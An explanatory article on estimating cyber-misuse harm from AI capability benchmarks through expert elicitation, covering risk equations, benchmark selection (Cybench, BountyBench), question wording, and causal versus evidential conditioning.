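# Eliciting Harm Probabilities Conditional on AI Capability Evaluation Results

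## Risk models, capability tests and conditional probabilities

AI developers and outside evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, such as computer-security puzzles, on which any model can be scored. Someone who has to decide whether to release the model, or how heavily to guard it, needs to know how many attacks would succeed that would otherwise have failed, and how much damage they would do. A score of 60% on security puzzles isn't enough to estimate this, because harm also depends on how many criminals want to use the model, how competent they already are and how well their targets defend themselves.

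Quantitative risk modelling tries to estimate harm from capability scores. Modellers set out the events that would have to occur before the harm, attach a number to each, and ask experts for the numbers that no records supply. They typically ask how likely a given step of an attack would be to succeed if a model could achieve a particular result on a test. The approach is new. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried it on a single step, the making of malware, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Both groups worked largely from SaferAI, a research organisation. Their colleagues Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*,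 state the premise behind the work, which is that a capability score is an input to a risk model rather than its output.

### The risk equation

A risk model breaks a harm down into the things that produce it. For deliberate misuse of AI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four factors:

expected annual damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that all steps succeed × damage per success

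Each quantity in the model, including each step in the third factor, is a node. In the following invented case, AI help changes only one of the six nodes.

| Node | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 10 |
| Group gets into the company's systems | 20% | 20% |
| Malware works, given entry | 25% | 35% |
| Group reaches the valuable data, given both | 40% | 40% |
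| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Expected annual damage** | **$8 million** | **$11.2 million** |

Without AI, 2% of the 200 attempts each year succeed (0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40), giving an expected four successful attacks a year. With AI, 2.8% succeed, giving an expected 5.6. These expected values are averages over many imagined years, so the number in any one year may be higher or lower.

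Raising the probability of one step from 25% to 35% increased the total by 40%, because the steps multiply and 35 is 40% more than 25. The same ten points on a step that already succeeded 80% of the time would have added only 12.5%. Murray and colleagues don't adjust any probability that starts above 85%, since AI can't add much there. The other factors aren't capped at 100%. If the same AI help also let each group make 15 attempts a year instead of ten, damage would reach $16.8 million, more than double the original figure.

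Attackers often have more than one way to complete a step, which changes how its probability is calculated. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of getting in through a deceptive email and an independent 10% chance of getting in through an unpatched server. The chance that at least one method works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%.

Modellers have to judge how finely to divide an attack into steps. Narrow questions are easier to think about and to match with benchmarks, and they help identify where attackers tend to get stuck. But each division commits the modeller to particular routes, and real attackers may take others. An expert who answers the broad question "will this group get in?" can allow for routes that nobody has listed. If experts answer narrow questions instead, each may picture a different attack, and the product of their answers may not correspond to any attack.

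Multiplying the four factors also ignores how one can affect another. If malware works more often, crime pays better and more groups may take it up. With 25 groups instead of 20, the right-hand column would come to $14 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method omits this link.

### Conditional probability, baseline and uplift

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred. It is written P(A | B), read "A given B", and equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). The 25% in the table is conditional on the group having got in. Groups that can get past a company's defences are probably also better than average at writing malware, so the figure for all groups would be lower, and using it would understate the damage. If each step's probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps, multiplying the probabilities is correct whether or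 not the steps are independent.

The 35% is also conditional on what the AI model can do. Modellers pick a measurable result, the indicator (or "key risk indicator"), and ask for the node's value at that result. So 35% might mean P(malware works | entry gained, and the group has a model that can solve puzzle X). An expert can give this number without believing that any such model exists or soon will. The method is attractive largely because experts answer once, in advance, and modellers look up the answer when a model reaches the score. That answer is accurate only to the extent that the world at that later date resembles the one the experts had in mind. If companies have improved their defences in the meantime, the true probability has fallen, but the score anchor (the test result at which the experts gave their estimate) is unchanged.

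The estimates are also conditional on the attacker having access to the model. In the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues told their experts to assume that the attacker could use the model's capabilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by having a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If only half the groups in the invented case had such access and the rest still succeeded at the step 25% of the time, the overall success rate would be 30%.

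The left-hand column of the table is the baseline, the value of each node when attackers get no useful help from AI. Modellers can estimate it largely from crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, then ask a specialist to check it. To test this kind of check, the SaferAI team sent a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that the check works, but the test involved only one reviewer and three false numbers, and a reviewer who catches planted errors might still miss a mistake that the whole field shares.

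Uplift is the change from the baseline due to AI help, here ten percentage points on the malware step and $3.2 million on the total. Murray and colleagues distinguish between a better chance of success ("efficacy uplift"), more attacks ("volume uplift") and the ability to go after richer or better-defended victims ("target uplift"). Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

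They also point out that the baseline is open to dispute. It could be a world without AI or the present world with its existing AI systems. A present-world baseline may include the company's own existing models or only those of its competitors. If every company counts its rivals' models as part of the baseline, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total risk climbs. When the feared harm is an AI system escaping human control, there is no AI-free version of the event to compare with.

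### Why modellers ask experts, and how

Touzet and colleagues name two sources that would be better than guessing, tests under nearly real conditions and a long record of incidents, but find that neither is available. Few incident reports involve AI, and a report about last year's model may reveal little about this year's. A model that doesn't exist yet has no record at all. Even a visible rise in crime would be hard to attribute, because the models and the attacks keep changing at the same time. Biological weapons are a partial exception, since the absence of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on how frequent they can be.

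The remaining option is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from people who know the subject. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used it for reactor risks. The SaferAI studies follow the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which grew out of Australian work on biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes it in detail. Each expert first makes an estimate alone. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates, under codenames, and the experts discuss them. The discussion is meant to reveal whether people have read the question differently or have evidence the others lack, not to produce agreement. Afterwards, each expert privately keeps or revises their estimate, and an analyst combines these second estimates mathematically.

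For each estimate, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Experts give the bounds before the best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. Ranges given with 70% confidence should contain the truth about 70% of the time. Since experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst rescales the ranges to a common level, often 80%. To rescale to 80%, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80 and divides by the stated confidence percentage. For example, if an expert's best guess for the malware step is 35%, with a range of 25% to 50% and 60% confidence, the rescaled range is about 22% to 55%. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that getting an 80% range this way reduces overconfidence.

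For the probability of a single event, they advise leaving out the fourth number, because it is awkward for experts to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief. Murray and colleagues keep it throughout. That is defensible if a node's value, such as the 25%, is the share of many attempts that succeed, because an expert can be more or less sure of such a rate.

In one of Hemming and colleagues' examples, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The first-round average was 10.16, although every expert but one had answered 0.50 or below. After discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. Most of the improvement must have come from the outlier's correction, so the example shows how easily one answer can distort a small group's average as well as how discussion can help.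 Divers can check such estimates by counting starfish, but nobody can yet count the attacks that a future model will make possible, so experts on AI risk seldom learn how far off they were.

Analysts combine experts' answers in different ways. Hemming and colleagues take plain averages of the lower bounds, the upper bounds and the best guesses, though they concede that large later comparisons favoured other methods. Murray and colleagues run a simulation that draws one expert at a time and uses that expert's numbers for the whole model. If half the experts say 30% and half say 60%, averaging gives 45%, which none of them believes, while the simulation uses 30% in some runs and 60% in others.

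"Elicitation" can also mean capability elicitation, which is the work of getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a test, for instance with better prompts or tools. Under-elicitation means falling short of this, which leaves the score below what the model could achieve. Expert elicitation and capability elicitation can fail independently. For example, experts may correctly judge that a model able to solve puzzle X would raise the probability of the malware step to 35%, while evaluators test the model so poorly that it appears unable to solve the puzzle. The modeller then uses too low a probability at every node that relies on that test. Murray and colleagues therefore expect that the probability of under-elicitation would matter more than any other single parameter if a risk model included it explicitly.

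### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Decision-makers can set thresholds for capability or for risk. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe harm may be. Other industries commonly use risk thresholds. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For AI, Koessler and colleagues imagine a rule that a system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

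AI companies' safety frameworks most commonly use capability thresholds, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley. The first version of Anthropic's policy tied levels of capability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still lists capability thresholds, including the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic now writes that it cannot specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it has added regular reports that assess the overall level of risk. Under the European Union's voluntary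 code for general-purpose AI, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, developers define risk tiers and describe the safeguards for each. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these tiers must also be based on model capabilities.

Capability thresholds are practical because evaluators can measure an ability far more reliably than anyone can estimate a harm. However, they don't show how much risk remains once safeguards are in place, or whether the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons represent the same level of danger. Risk thresholds would show both if the underlying estimates were sound, but they also give a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting up the estimate as one remedy. For example, one assessor could judge how likely someone is to acquire a pathogen and another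 how likely they are to release it, so that neither controls the total.

Their main recommendation is to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which requires the conditional probabilities. Suppose a regulator decides that expected damage in the invented case must stay below $10 million a year. With the other nodes fixed, expected damage is $32 million times the probability that the malware works, so it reaches the limit when that probability is 31.25%. The capability threshold is then the test result at which experts estimate the probability to be 31.25%. An expert whose best guess is 35% for a model that solves puzzle X would place that model over the threshold. The same expert's rescaled range of 22% to 55% includes 31.25%, which is a good reason to follow Koessler and colleagues in letting such estimates inform a decision without determining it. Murray and colleagues go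 further and advise against using the exact numbers from their nine models for any decisions for now.

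## Choosing the test results that probabilities are conditioned on

In the invented case, experts gave a probability for a criminal group whose AI model could solve "puzzle X". Anyone running a real study has to choose the puzzle, and the choice matters because whether the model can solve it is nearly all the experts know about the model. If puzzle X has little to do with writing malware, the experts have to guess, and combining their guesses won't help.

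### Six criteria for an indicator

In their December 2025 methodology, Murray and colleagues choose benchmarks by six criteria, three of which they treat as essential. First, a benchmark must be unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum. When several models score close to 100%, their scores no longer show which is more capable, and experts can't use the benchmark to imagine a model better than today's. Second, researchers must accept the benchmark as a sound measure. Murray and colleagues judge this by its citations and its presence on influential leaderboards, which reflect popularity as much as quality. Third, the tasks must be relevant to the node. Specialists check this before the estimating begins.

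Benchmarks that are both widely accepted and unsaturated are hard to find, because citations take time to build up and models improve in the meantime. On Cybench, which the SaferAI team later used, scores rose from about 20% to about 60% between two Claude models released in 2025.

The other three criteria make estimation easier, and Murray and colleagues say future work could relax them. Scoring must be fixed, which rules out benchmarks where another AI model grades the answers. If someone replaced the grader, a score of 60% would no longer mean what it did when the experts gave their probabilities. Tasks should also be realistic and substantial. Experts can infer almost nothing about an attack from a correct answer to one multiple-choice question, so they would have to weigh hundreds of answers at once.

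The last criterion is that the tasks have a clear order of difficulty. Assuming a model that can solve a hard task can also solve every easier one, a single task can represent a level of ability. This assumption reduces the possible combinations of success and failure on ten tasks from 1,024 to eleven.

### Cybench and BountyBench

For their cyber report, Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. They rejected many of the others because the tests consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on AI graders.

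*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 challenges from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams look for weaknesses in a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The challenges cover cryptography, web security, forensics and other skills. In one, a website asks for a username, a password and a one-time code. The solver has to notice that the source code contains the username and password, and that the site accepts a true-or-false value in place of the one-time code. A program then scores the submitted flag 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. *Cybench* uses only competitions held between 2022 and 2024, to reduce the chance that models had seen the solutions in training.

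*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues) uses real software instead. Its 40 tasks are based on flaws in 25 open-source systems, and bug bounty programmes had paid the people who found these flaws between $10 and $30,485. One flaw let any user of a developer platform delete another user's project. There are three kinds of task for each flaw. In Detect tasks, the AI agent has to find a flaw without being told about it, and show an attack that works on the current version of the software but fails on a repaired one. In Exploit tasks, it is given a description of the flaw and has to attack it. In Patch tasks, it has to repair the flaw. The five agents in the original tests succeeded on at most 5% of Detect tasks, but on 32.5% to 67.5% of Exploit tasks.

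Murray and colleagues use Detect because it is the hardest task and, in their view, the most relevant to the attacks they study. For ransomware, it is debatable whether Detect is the most relevant, because criminal groups often attack flaws that are already public, which is closer to Exploit. A model would have reached a given score on Exploit much sooner.

### Ranking the tasks

Cybench measures a challenge's difficulty by its first solve time, the time the fastest human team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, they were a fairly good guide to which challenges AI models could solve. Zhang and colleagues found that, without hints, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker ones succeeded.

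First solve time is still a noisy measure of difficulty. A tedious challenge can take a long time without being difficult, and the fastest team's time may differ greatly from a typical team's. Challenges that are easy for people may also be hard for models. In the 2024 tests, all eight models failed a challenge called Urgent, which had a first solve time of 4 minutes, although several solved Flag Command, which had a first solve time of 6 minutes. Urgent was later the easiest Cybench task that SaferAI showed its human experts, who had to imagine a model that could solve Urgent but nothing harder. Several real models had instead failed Urgent and solved a task with a longer first solve time.

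BountyBench has no comparable measure, and Murray and colleagues found that bounty size was a poor guide to difficulty. They had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: by giving each a difficulty score, by estimating how long a person would need, by repeatedly removing the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly removing the hardest. They then merged the four lists with a Borda count, a voting method that gives each task points for its position in each list and adds them up. In the invented three-task example below, the easiest task in a list gets 0 points and the hardest gets 2.

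| Method | Order, easiest first | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty score | A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated human time | B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Removing the easiest | A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Removing the hardest | A, C, B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **A, B, C** | **1** | **4** | **7** |

The merged order is A, B, C, even though two of the four lists disagree with it. The totals show only order, so task C may be slightly harder than B or a hundred times harder. Since one language model produced all four lists, merging them reduces errors that vary between lists but not errors that recur in all of them. As a check, a cybersecurity expert independently ranked some of the tasks, and Murray and colleagues report that the human and automated rankings agreed closely.

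That agreement concerns how hard the tasks look, and the best BountyBench result available to the SaferAI team suggests that models don't solve them in that order. OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, had solved five Detect tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. (The ranking has 47 entries, although the report's main text says there are 40 tasks.) To turn this result into a single level, Murray and colleagues added the five positions, which gives 113, and found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than that. The first 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. It had solved only two of those, plus three ranked much harder. By the same rule, a model that solved only the three hardest tasks would count as able to solve the 16 easiest.

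### Sampling the tasks

Every task shown to the experts adds to their work. In SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of five tasks at ten nodes, and gave a range and a written rationale for each. The team therefore selected ten tasks per benchmark as score anchors and gave the human experts five of them. To select the tasks, the team took them at regular intervals along each ranking, then swapped some for a neighbour that tested a different skill.

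From Cybench, the human experts saw the tasks at positions 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38 in a list of 42, which includes two extra challenges from the benchmark's code repository. A model could solve all five and still fail the four hardest challenges. From BountyBench, the experts saw the tasks at positions 3, 16, 31, 42 and 47. The team's rule is to round an agent's level down to the nearest of these positions, so the task at position 3 is the right match for an agent at level 14. The team used the task at position 16 instead, apparently because their calculation listed its position as 13. Their "state of the art" result for human experts therefore assumes a more capable agent than the rule allows. However, they note that the public leaderboard lacked newer models, which would make the assumed level too low.

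### Matching benchmarks to nodes

Each node gets the benchmark with the most tasks relevant to it. For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues made these assignments:

| Node | Benchmark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | BountyBench | Tasks involve attacking public-facing software |
| Running malicious code | BountyBench | Realistic working environment |
| Gaining administrator rights | BountyBench | Tasks target this skill |
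| Spreading through the network | Cybench | A few tasks involve several servers, but neither benchmark fits well |
| Encrypting the data | Cybench | Cryptography tasks |
| Extorting payment | Cybench | Strong encryption may help in negotiations, but neither benchmark fits well |
| Number of groups | BountyBench | Easier early steps should attract more groups |
| Attempts per group | BountyBench | Easier early steps should allow more attempts |
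| Recovery cost | Cybench | Encryption affects how hard the data is to recover |
| Size of ransom | Cybench | Probably not closely related to either benchmark |

The match is good for getting in and gaining administrator rights, but several of the other matches are weak. The "realistic working environment" is Kali Linux, a set of security-testing tools that Cybench also uses, so it is not a reason to prefer BountyBench.

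The largest gap is social engineering, the manipulation of people rather than software. Two of SaferAI's nine attack models begin with deceptive emails, but neither benchmark tests social engineering, so experts have to infer how persuasively a model writes from how well it finds bugs. The selection criteria probably contribute to this gap, because persuasion is hard to score without a human or AI judge, and the criteria require fixed scoring, which excludes AI judges.

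Another problem with the number of attackers is that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation may not be technical, as some experts argued in the SaferAI workshop. The LockBit group, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a model that finds more bugs doesn't remove that obstacle. Similarly, ransom payments depend heavily on the victim's finances and company policy. Errors in these nodes can be especially damaging because neither number has an upper limit.

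Using two benchmarks for one node would capture more of the relevant abilities, but with five levels on each, experts would have to estimate probabilities for 25 combinations instead of five. Murray and colleagues hope eventually to combine several benchmarks into one underlying measure of ability. They also suggest that a benchmark may be unsuitable if experts' estimates of uplift stay low from the easiest task to the hardest. Low estimates could also mean that AI has little effect on that node, and the estimates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

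### Alternatives to benchmarks

Modellers could condition on other kinds of evidence. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. In red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Incident reports document real events in which AI played a part.

| Evidence | Cost | Useful lifespan | Closeness to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Low, mostly automated | Long, until models saturate it | Distant: isolated technical tasks |
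| Red-teaming | High | Short, tied to one model | Closer: specialists attempt actual misuse |
| Uplift trial | High | Short, tied to one model | Closer: measures the help people get |
| Incident report | Low per report, but few exist | Short, may not apply to new models | Closest: harm or attempted harm |

Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming and uplift trials the most comprehensive of these tests, but choose benchmarks because they are cheaper and last longer. Some trials are also impossible to run. For example, researchers cannot recruit a state intelligence service to spy on a defence contractor with and without AI.

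In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues add that uplift trials can measure only existing systems, whereas experts can estimate the effect of a benchmark score that no model has reached. But experts can also consider a trial result that nobody has obtained. Luca Righetti, whose work the methodology cites, has made estimates for a hypothetical AI system that raises the share of science undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. This kind of result measures something much closer to the harm than a score on security puzzles does. However, someone has to run a new trial for each new model to find out whether it has reached that level.

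### Indicators in developers' safety frameworks

AI companies could use the same approach by naming in advance the test results that would oblige them to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, including whether they set numerical thresholds for indicators. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on that criterion, which means they barely mention such thresholds or don't mention them at all. Many use terms like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". SaferAI carried out the audit, and its staff helped write the risk management framework that the criteria come from, so low scores partly reflect how far companies are from an approach the auditors favour, although it is easy to verify that the numbers are missing.

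OpenAI has one of the clearest numerical thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by enabling, for several months, improvements as large as that from o1 to o3, two of the company's earlier models, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. Because this threshold measures real progress rather than a test score, OpenAI would learn that a model had crossed it only after the speed-up had begun. Meta's framework mentions reliably completing complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional's level, which is close to what Cybench measures, but it sets no score. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version of August 2025. By then, its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

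Some companies quantify the harm instead. xAI refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But Stelling and colleagues found no company that combined severity with probability to define how much risk it would accept. Without that figure, a company can't use the method Koessler and colleagues propose, which works backwards from acceptable risk to a test result.

The audit covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not its replacement of February 2026, which leaves open exactly which evaluations will count.

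## Wording the question put to the experts

Once modellers have chosen their tasks, they ask the experts the same question about each one: if this is the hardest task an AI model can solve, how likely is the attacker to succeed at this step? Murray and colleagues used wording almost this brief in the malware pilot, and the experts asked whether the model solves the task once or consistently, and whether it needs one attempt or several. They also asked how good the criminals are at using AI, how long they have, and how strong the defences are. Several experts had already answered on different assumptions, and the team later dropped the answers of two who had misread the question.

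### Reliability and the number of attempts

AI models can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so "can solve" has to be defined by a success rate. In their later methodology, Murray and colleagues set the rate at more than nine times out of ten. Their cyber report instead defines a model's level as the hardest task it completes in one try (a "single-sample test").

The two definitions can put the same model at very different levels. Suppose a model always solves a benchmark's easy tasks and has a 20% chance of solving each of four hard ones. The nine-in-ten rule places it at the level of the easy tasks. But in a single run through the benchmark, it has a 59% chance of solving at least one hard task (1 − 0.8⁴), which is enough to raise its level under the other definition. The modeller would then apply a probability that experts gave for a reliable model to an unreliable one.

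The single try is popular because it takes little testing, whereas showing that a model meets the nine-in-ten standard takes many runs. A model that solves a task only 75% of the time will succeed ten times in a row in about one of every 18 series of ten runs. Ruling out a success rate of 90% or less with 95% confidence takes 29 straight successes. Published results rarely allow such a check. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks typically report single figures without confidence intervals, and recommends calling these figures observed frequencies instead of probabilities.

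Extra attempts raise a model's apparent level further. The BountyBench results in the cyber report count a task as solved if the agent succeeds in any of three tries, so a model that solves a task half the time passes 87.5% of such tests. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly overstates what the agent can do. The number of tries allowed should depend on the attack step. Someone cracking stolen passwords on their own computer can run the model a hundred times and keep the answer that works, whereas a single mistake inside a company's network may set off an alarm.

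The experts' answers also need a unit, such as the probability of success per attempt. The methodology's sample question asks how likely it is that a group "could develop this type of malware", which an expert might read as the chance of ever succeeding. If each attempt has a 25% chance and the group makes four independent attempts, it has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. But the risk equation already multiplies by the number of attempts, so using 68% would count the attempts twice. The SaferAI team used better wording when it also put the question to language models playing cybersecurity experts, asking for the average success rate across many attempts by attackers of varying skill against varying defences.

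### What the task stands for

Describing a task as the "hardest" a model can solve sets both a lower and an upper limit on the model's capability. Under the methodology, experts are told that the model also solves easier tasks and that it mostly fails or makes mistakes on anything harder. Without the upper limit, "a model that can solve puzzle X" would include a model that can solve everything, and the answers would partly reflect how common each expert expects such models to be.

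Experts also have to decide how much one task reveals about a model's other abilities. In the pilot's Unbreakable challenge, a model has to get a command past restrictions on what a Python program will accept. One expert thought the trick itself would be of limited use to a malware writer. Another thought a model that could work under such tight restrictions could probably help attackers spread through a network and avoid detection. The second expert was judging the model's level of ability rather than the specific skill, and the later methodology encourages experts to do the same by inferring what else such a model could do. The simulated experts were to treat a poor match between task and attack step as a reason for more uncertainty, but not necessarily for a lower estimate.

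This makes the estimate depend on the model being typical. A model trained heavily on capture-the-flag puzzles may reach the score without the other abilities that the experts inferred from that score.

### The attacker, the time and the target

In both the cyber report and the pilot, safeguards don't hinder the attackers. The pilot also let attackers use the AI model in any form, from a chatbot to part of a larger program. Neither assumption specifies how well they use it. The ransomware model describes a group of about ten people with around $1 million, but the published summary doesn't mention their experience with AI. Scaffolds can greatly affect an AI model's score, so an expert who imagines criminals typing questions into a chatbot may be picturing a weaker system than the one evaluators tested.

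Time matters partly because a group with a week can retry far more often than a group with an afternoon. It can also affect whether the group gets caught. In the ransomware workshop, some experts argued that AI would help attackers gain administrator rights faster, at a stage where the risk of detection is high, although speed matters less against automated defences.

The ransomware model specifies a target company with 75 to 250 employees, annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million and fairly basic security. Under the methodology, experts then judge which defences would keep working however capable the attackers' AI model became. The methodology doesn't specify whether the defenders have the same AI model, which could matter more than anything else in the question.

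### Turning a percentage into a hardest task

Experts give probabilities for individual tasks, but developers often publish only a percentage. The cyber report's treatment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, shows how the team converts one into the other:

1. Anthropic reported that the model solved 55% of 37 Cybench challenges, or about 20.
2. The team's ranking contains 42 challenges. They assume that the model would have failed the five that Anthropic didn't run, which lowers the score to 20 out of 42, or 48%.
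3. They assume that the 20 it solved were the 20 easiest. Number 20 in order of first solve time is a challenge called RPGO, at 45 minutes.
4. They round down to the nearest score anchor. For the simulated experts, who saw ten Cybench tasks, this is number 19, at 43 minutes. For the human experts, who saw five, it is number 11, at 11 minutes.

For the human panel, the last step discards much of the result. A model that the conversion places at 45 minutes gets the estimate for a model that mostly fails at anything above 11 minutes.

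The team also tried two other conversions based on a breakdown by difficulty. The model solved about 99% of challenges with a first solve time under 21 minutes, 50% of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the rest. Counting only the first group gives the 11-minute anchor. Adding the easier half of the second group gives RPGO again. Murray and colleagues call the results "almost perfectly consistent", but the human panel's results agree largely because every level from 11 to 23 rounds down to the same anchor. For the simulated experts, one method gives 11 minutes and the other two give 43.

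A score of 50% is also ambiguous. The model may solve half the tasks every time and the rest never, or it may solve every task half the time, in which case no task meets the nine-in-ten standard.

The third step causes the most trouble, because models don't always fail tasks in order of difficulty. Suppose ten tasks are ranked from easiest to hardest. Model A solves tasks 1 to 5, and model B solves tasks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Both score 50%, so both convert to level 5, but the experts were only asked about a model like A. If the attack step resembles task 10, B is more dangerous than its level suggests. If the step also requires the skills in tasks 1 and 3, B may be less dangerous. Results for individual tasks would show the difference, but the experts would still not have given an estimate for B.

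As a partial remedy, the risk model allows the modeller to spread weight over several levels. If experts gave 30% at level 5 and 40% at level 8, equal weights would produce 35%. Murray and colleagues mention this option but put all the weight on one task. Spreading the weight would help when the modeller is unsure of a model's level, but it wouldn't help much with model B, which has no single level.

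### Evidential and causal readings

The word "if" in the question can mean two things. On the evidential reading, the score is evidence about the world, and experts should ask what else is probably true in a world where a model achieves it. On the causal reading, they should imagine adding the model to the world and changing nothing else. The usual notation is P(A | B) for the first and P(A | do(B)) for the second. The "do" comes from the do-calculus of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way of predicting the effects of deliberate interventions.

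The earlier example of the invented criminal groups shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose AI progress over the coming period is equally likely to be slow or fast. If it is fast, a model will probably solve puzzle X, but companies will also have installed AI-based detection.

| | Slow progress, old defences | Fast progress, new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model solves puzzle X | 20% | 80% |
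| Malware works without AI help | 30% | 20% |
| Malware works with a model that solves X | 45% | 25% |

On the causal reading, giving the groups such a model provides no evidence about which world they are in, so the two worlds stay equally likely. The malware works 35% of the time, against a baseline of 25%. On the evidential reading, a model having solved X makes the fast world 80% likely. The malware works 29% of the time (0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 45%), against a baseline of 22%. The regulator in the earlier example set the limit at 31.25%, so the model exceeds it only on the causal reading.

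The gap could also be in the opposite direction, for example if fast progress produced many more criminals skilled in using AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and $70 billion if it is rapid. The rapid scenario describes a whole world in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The extra $24 billion therefore includes the effects of everything experts expect to accompany such progress, and the institute says it has only "partially" identified the added risk.

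An evidential condition can even reflect factors unrelated to attackers. In Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts*, made in spring 2025, forecasters expected Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to receive 341 reports of ransomware attacks in the year to the end of August. They expected 353 if a model reached 30% on Cybench's public leaderboard by then, which they thought 39% likely. The forecast of 341 already includes the chance that a model would reach that score. If the central estimates behave like averages, the forecast without the score would be about 333, and the difference between the two cases would be 20 reports instead of 12. Part of that difference may have little to do with better AI. One forecaster was 95% sure that a capable enough model would exist, but only 45% sure that the leaderboard would show it. Another said the condition was mainly a sign of how keen the Cybench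 team was to update its website.

The right reading depends on the decision. A company considering a release needs the causal answer because it controls the release, while an insurer setting next year's premiums needs the evidential one. SaferAI's question is closer to the causal reading, since it specifies a group with access to a "theoretical" model. This makes the answers harder to check later against crime statistics, which also reflect changes in everything besides the models.

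Under the causal reading, experts still need to know whether to count people's reactions. After a release, defenders might use the model to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them. A high estimate might also prompt companies to improve their security, which would make the estimate what *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a self-defeating prophecy. Modellers can avoid both problems by specifying the defences in the condition: "Assume that companies' defences, and the other AI models available to attackers, are as they were on 1 January 2027. Now give this group a model that solves puzzle X."

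### The same score at a later date

The faster defences improve, the more that date matters. Suppose one company in five has the new detection today, and nine in ten will have it in two years. Given the success rates in the table, a model that solves puzzle X today makes the malware work 41% of the time, compared with 27% if no model solves it until two years from now. With the other nodes unchanged, that delay reduces expected annual damage from $13.1 million to $8.6 million, below the regulator's $10 million limit.

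The baseline also falls, from 28% to 21%. A modeller who updated the first figure but kept the old baseline would calculate an uplift of minus one percentage point instead of the correct six.

Delay doesn't always reduce risk. In two years, criminals may have had more practice with AI, and anyone may be able to download models comparable to one that was once closely guarded. Still, both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey agreed that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe by leaving less time to adapt.

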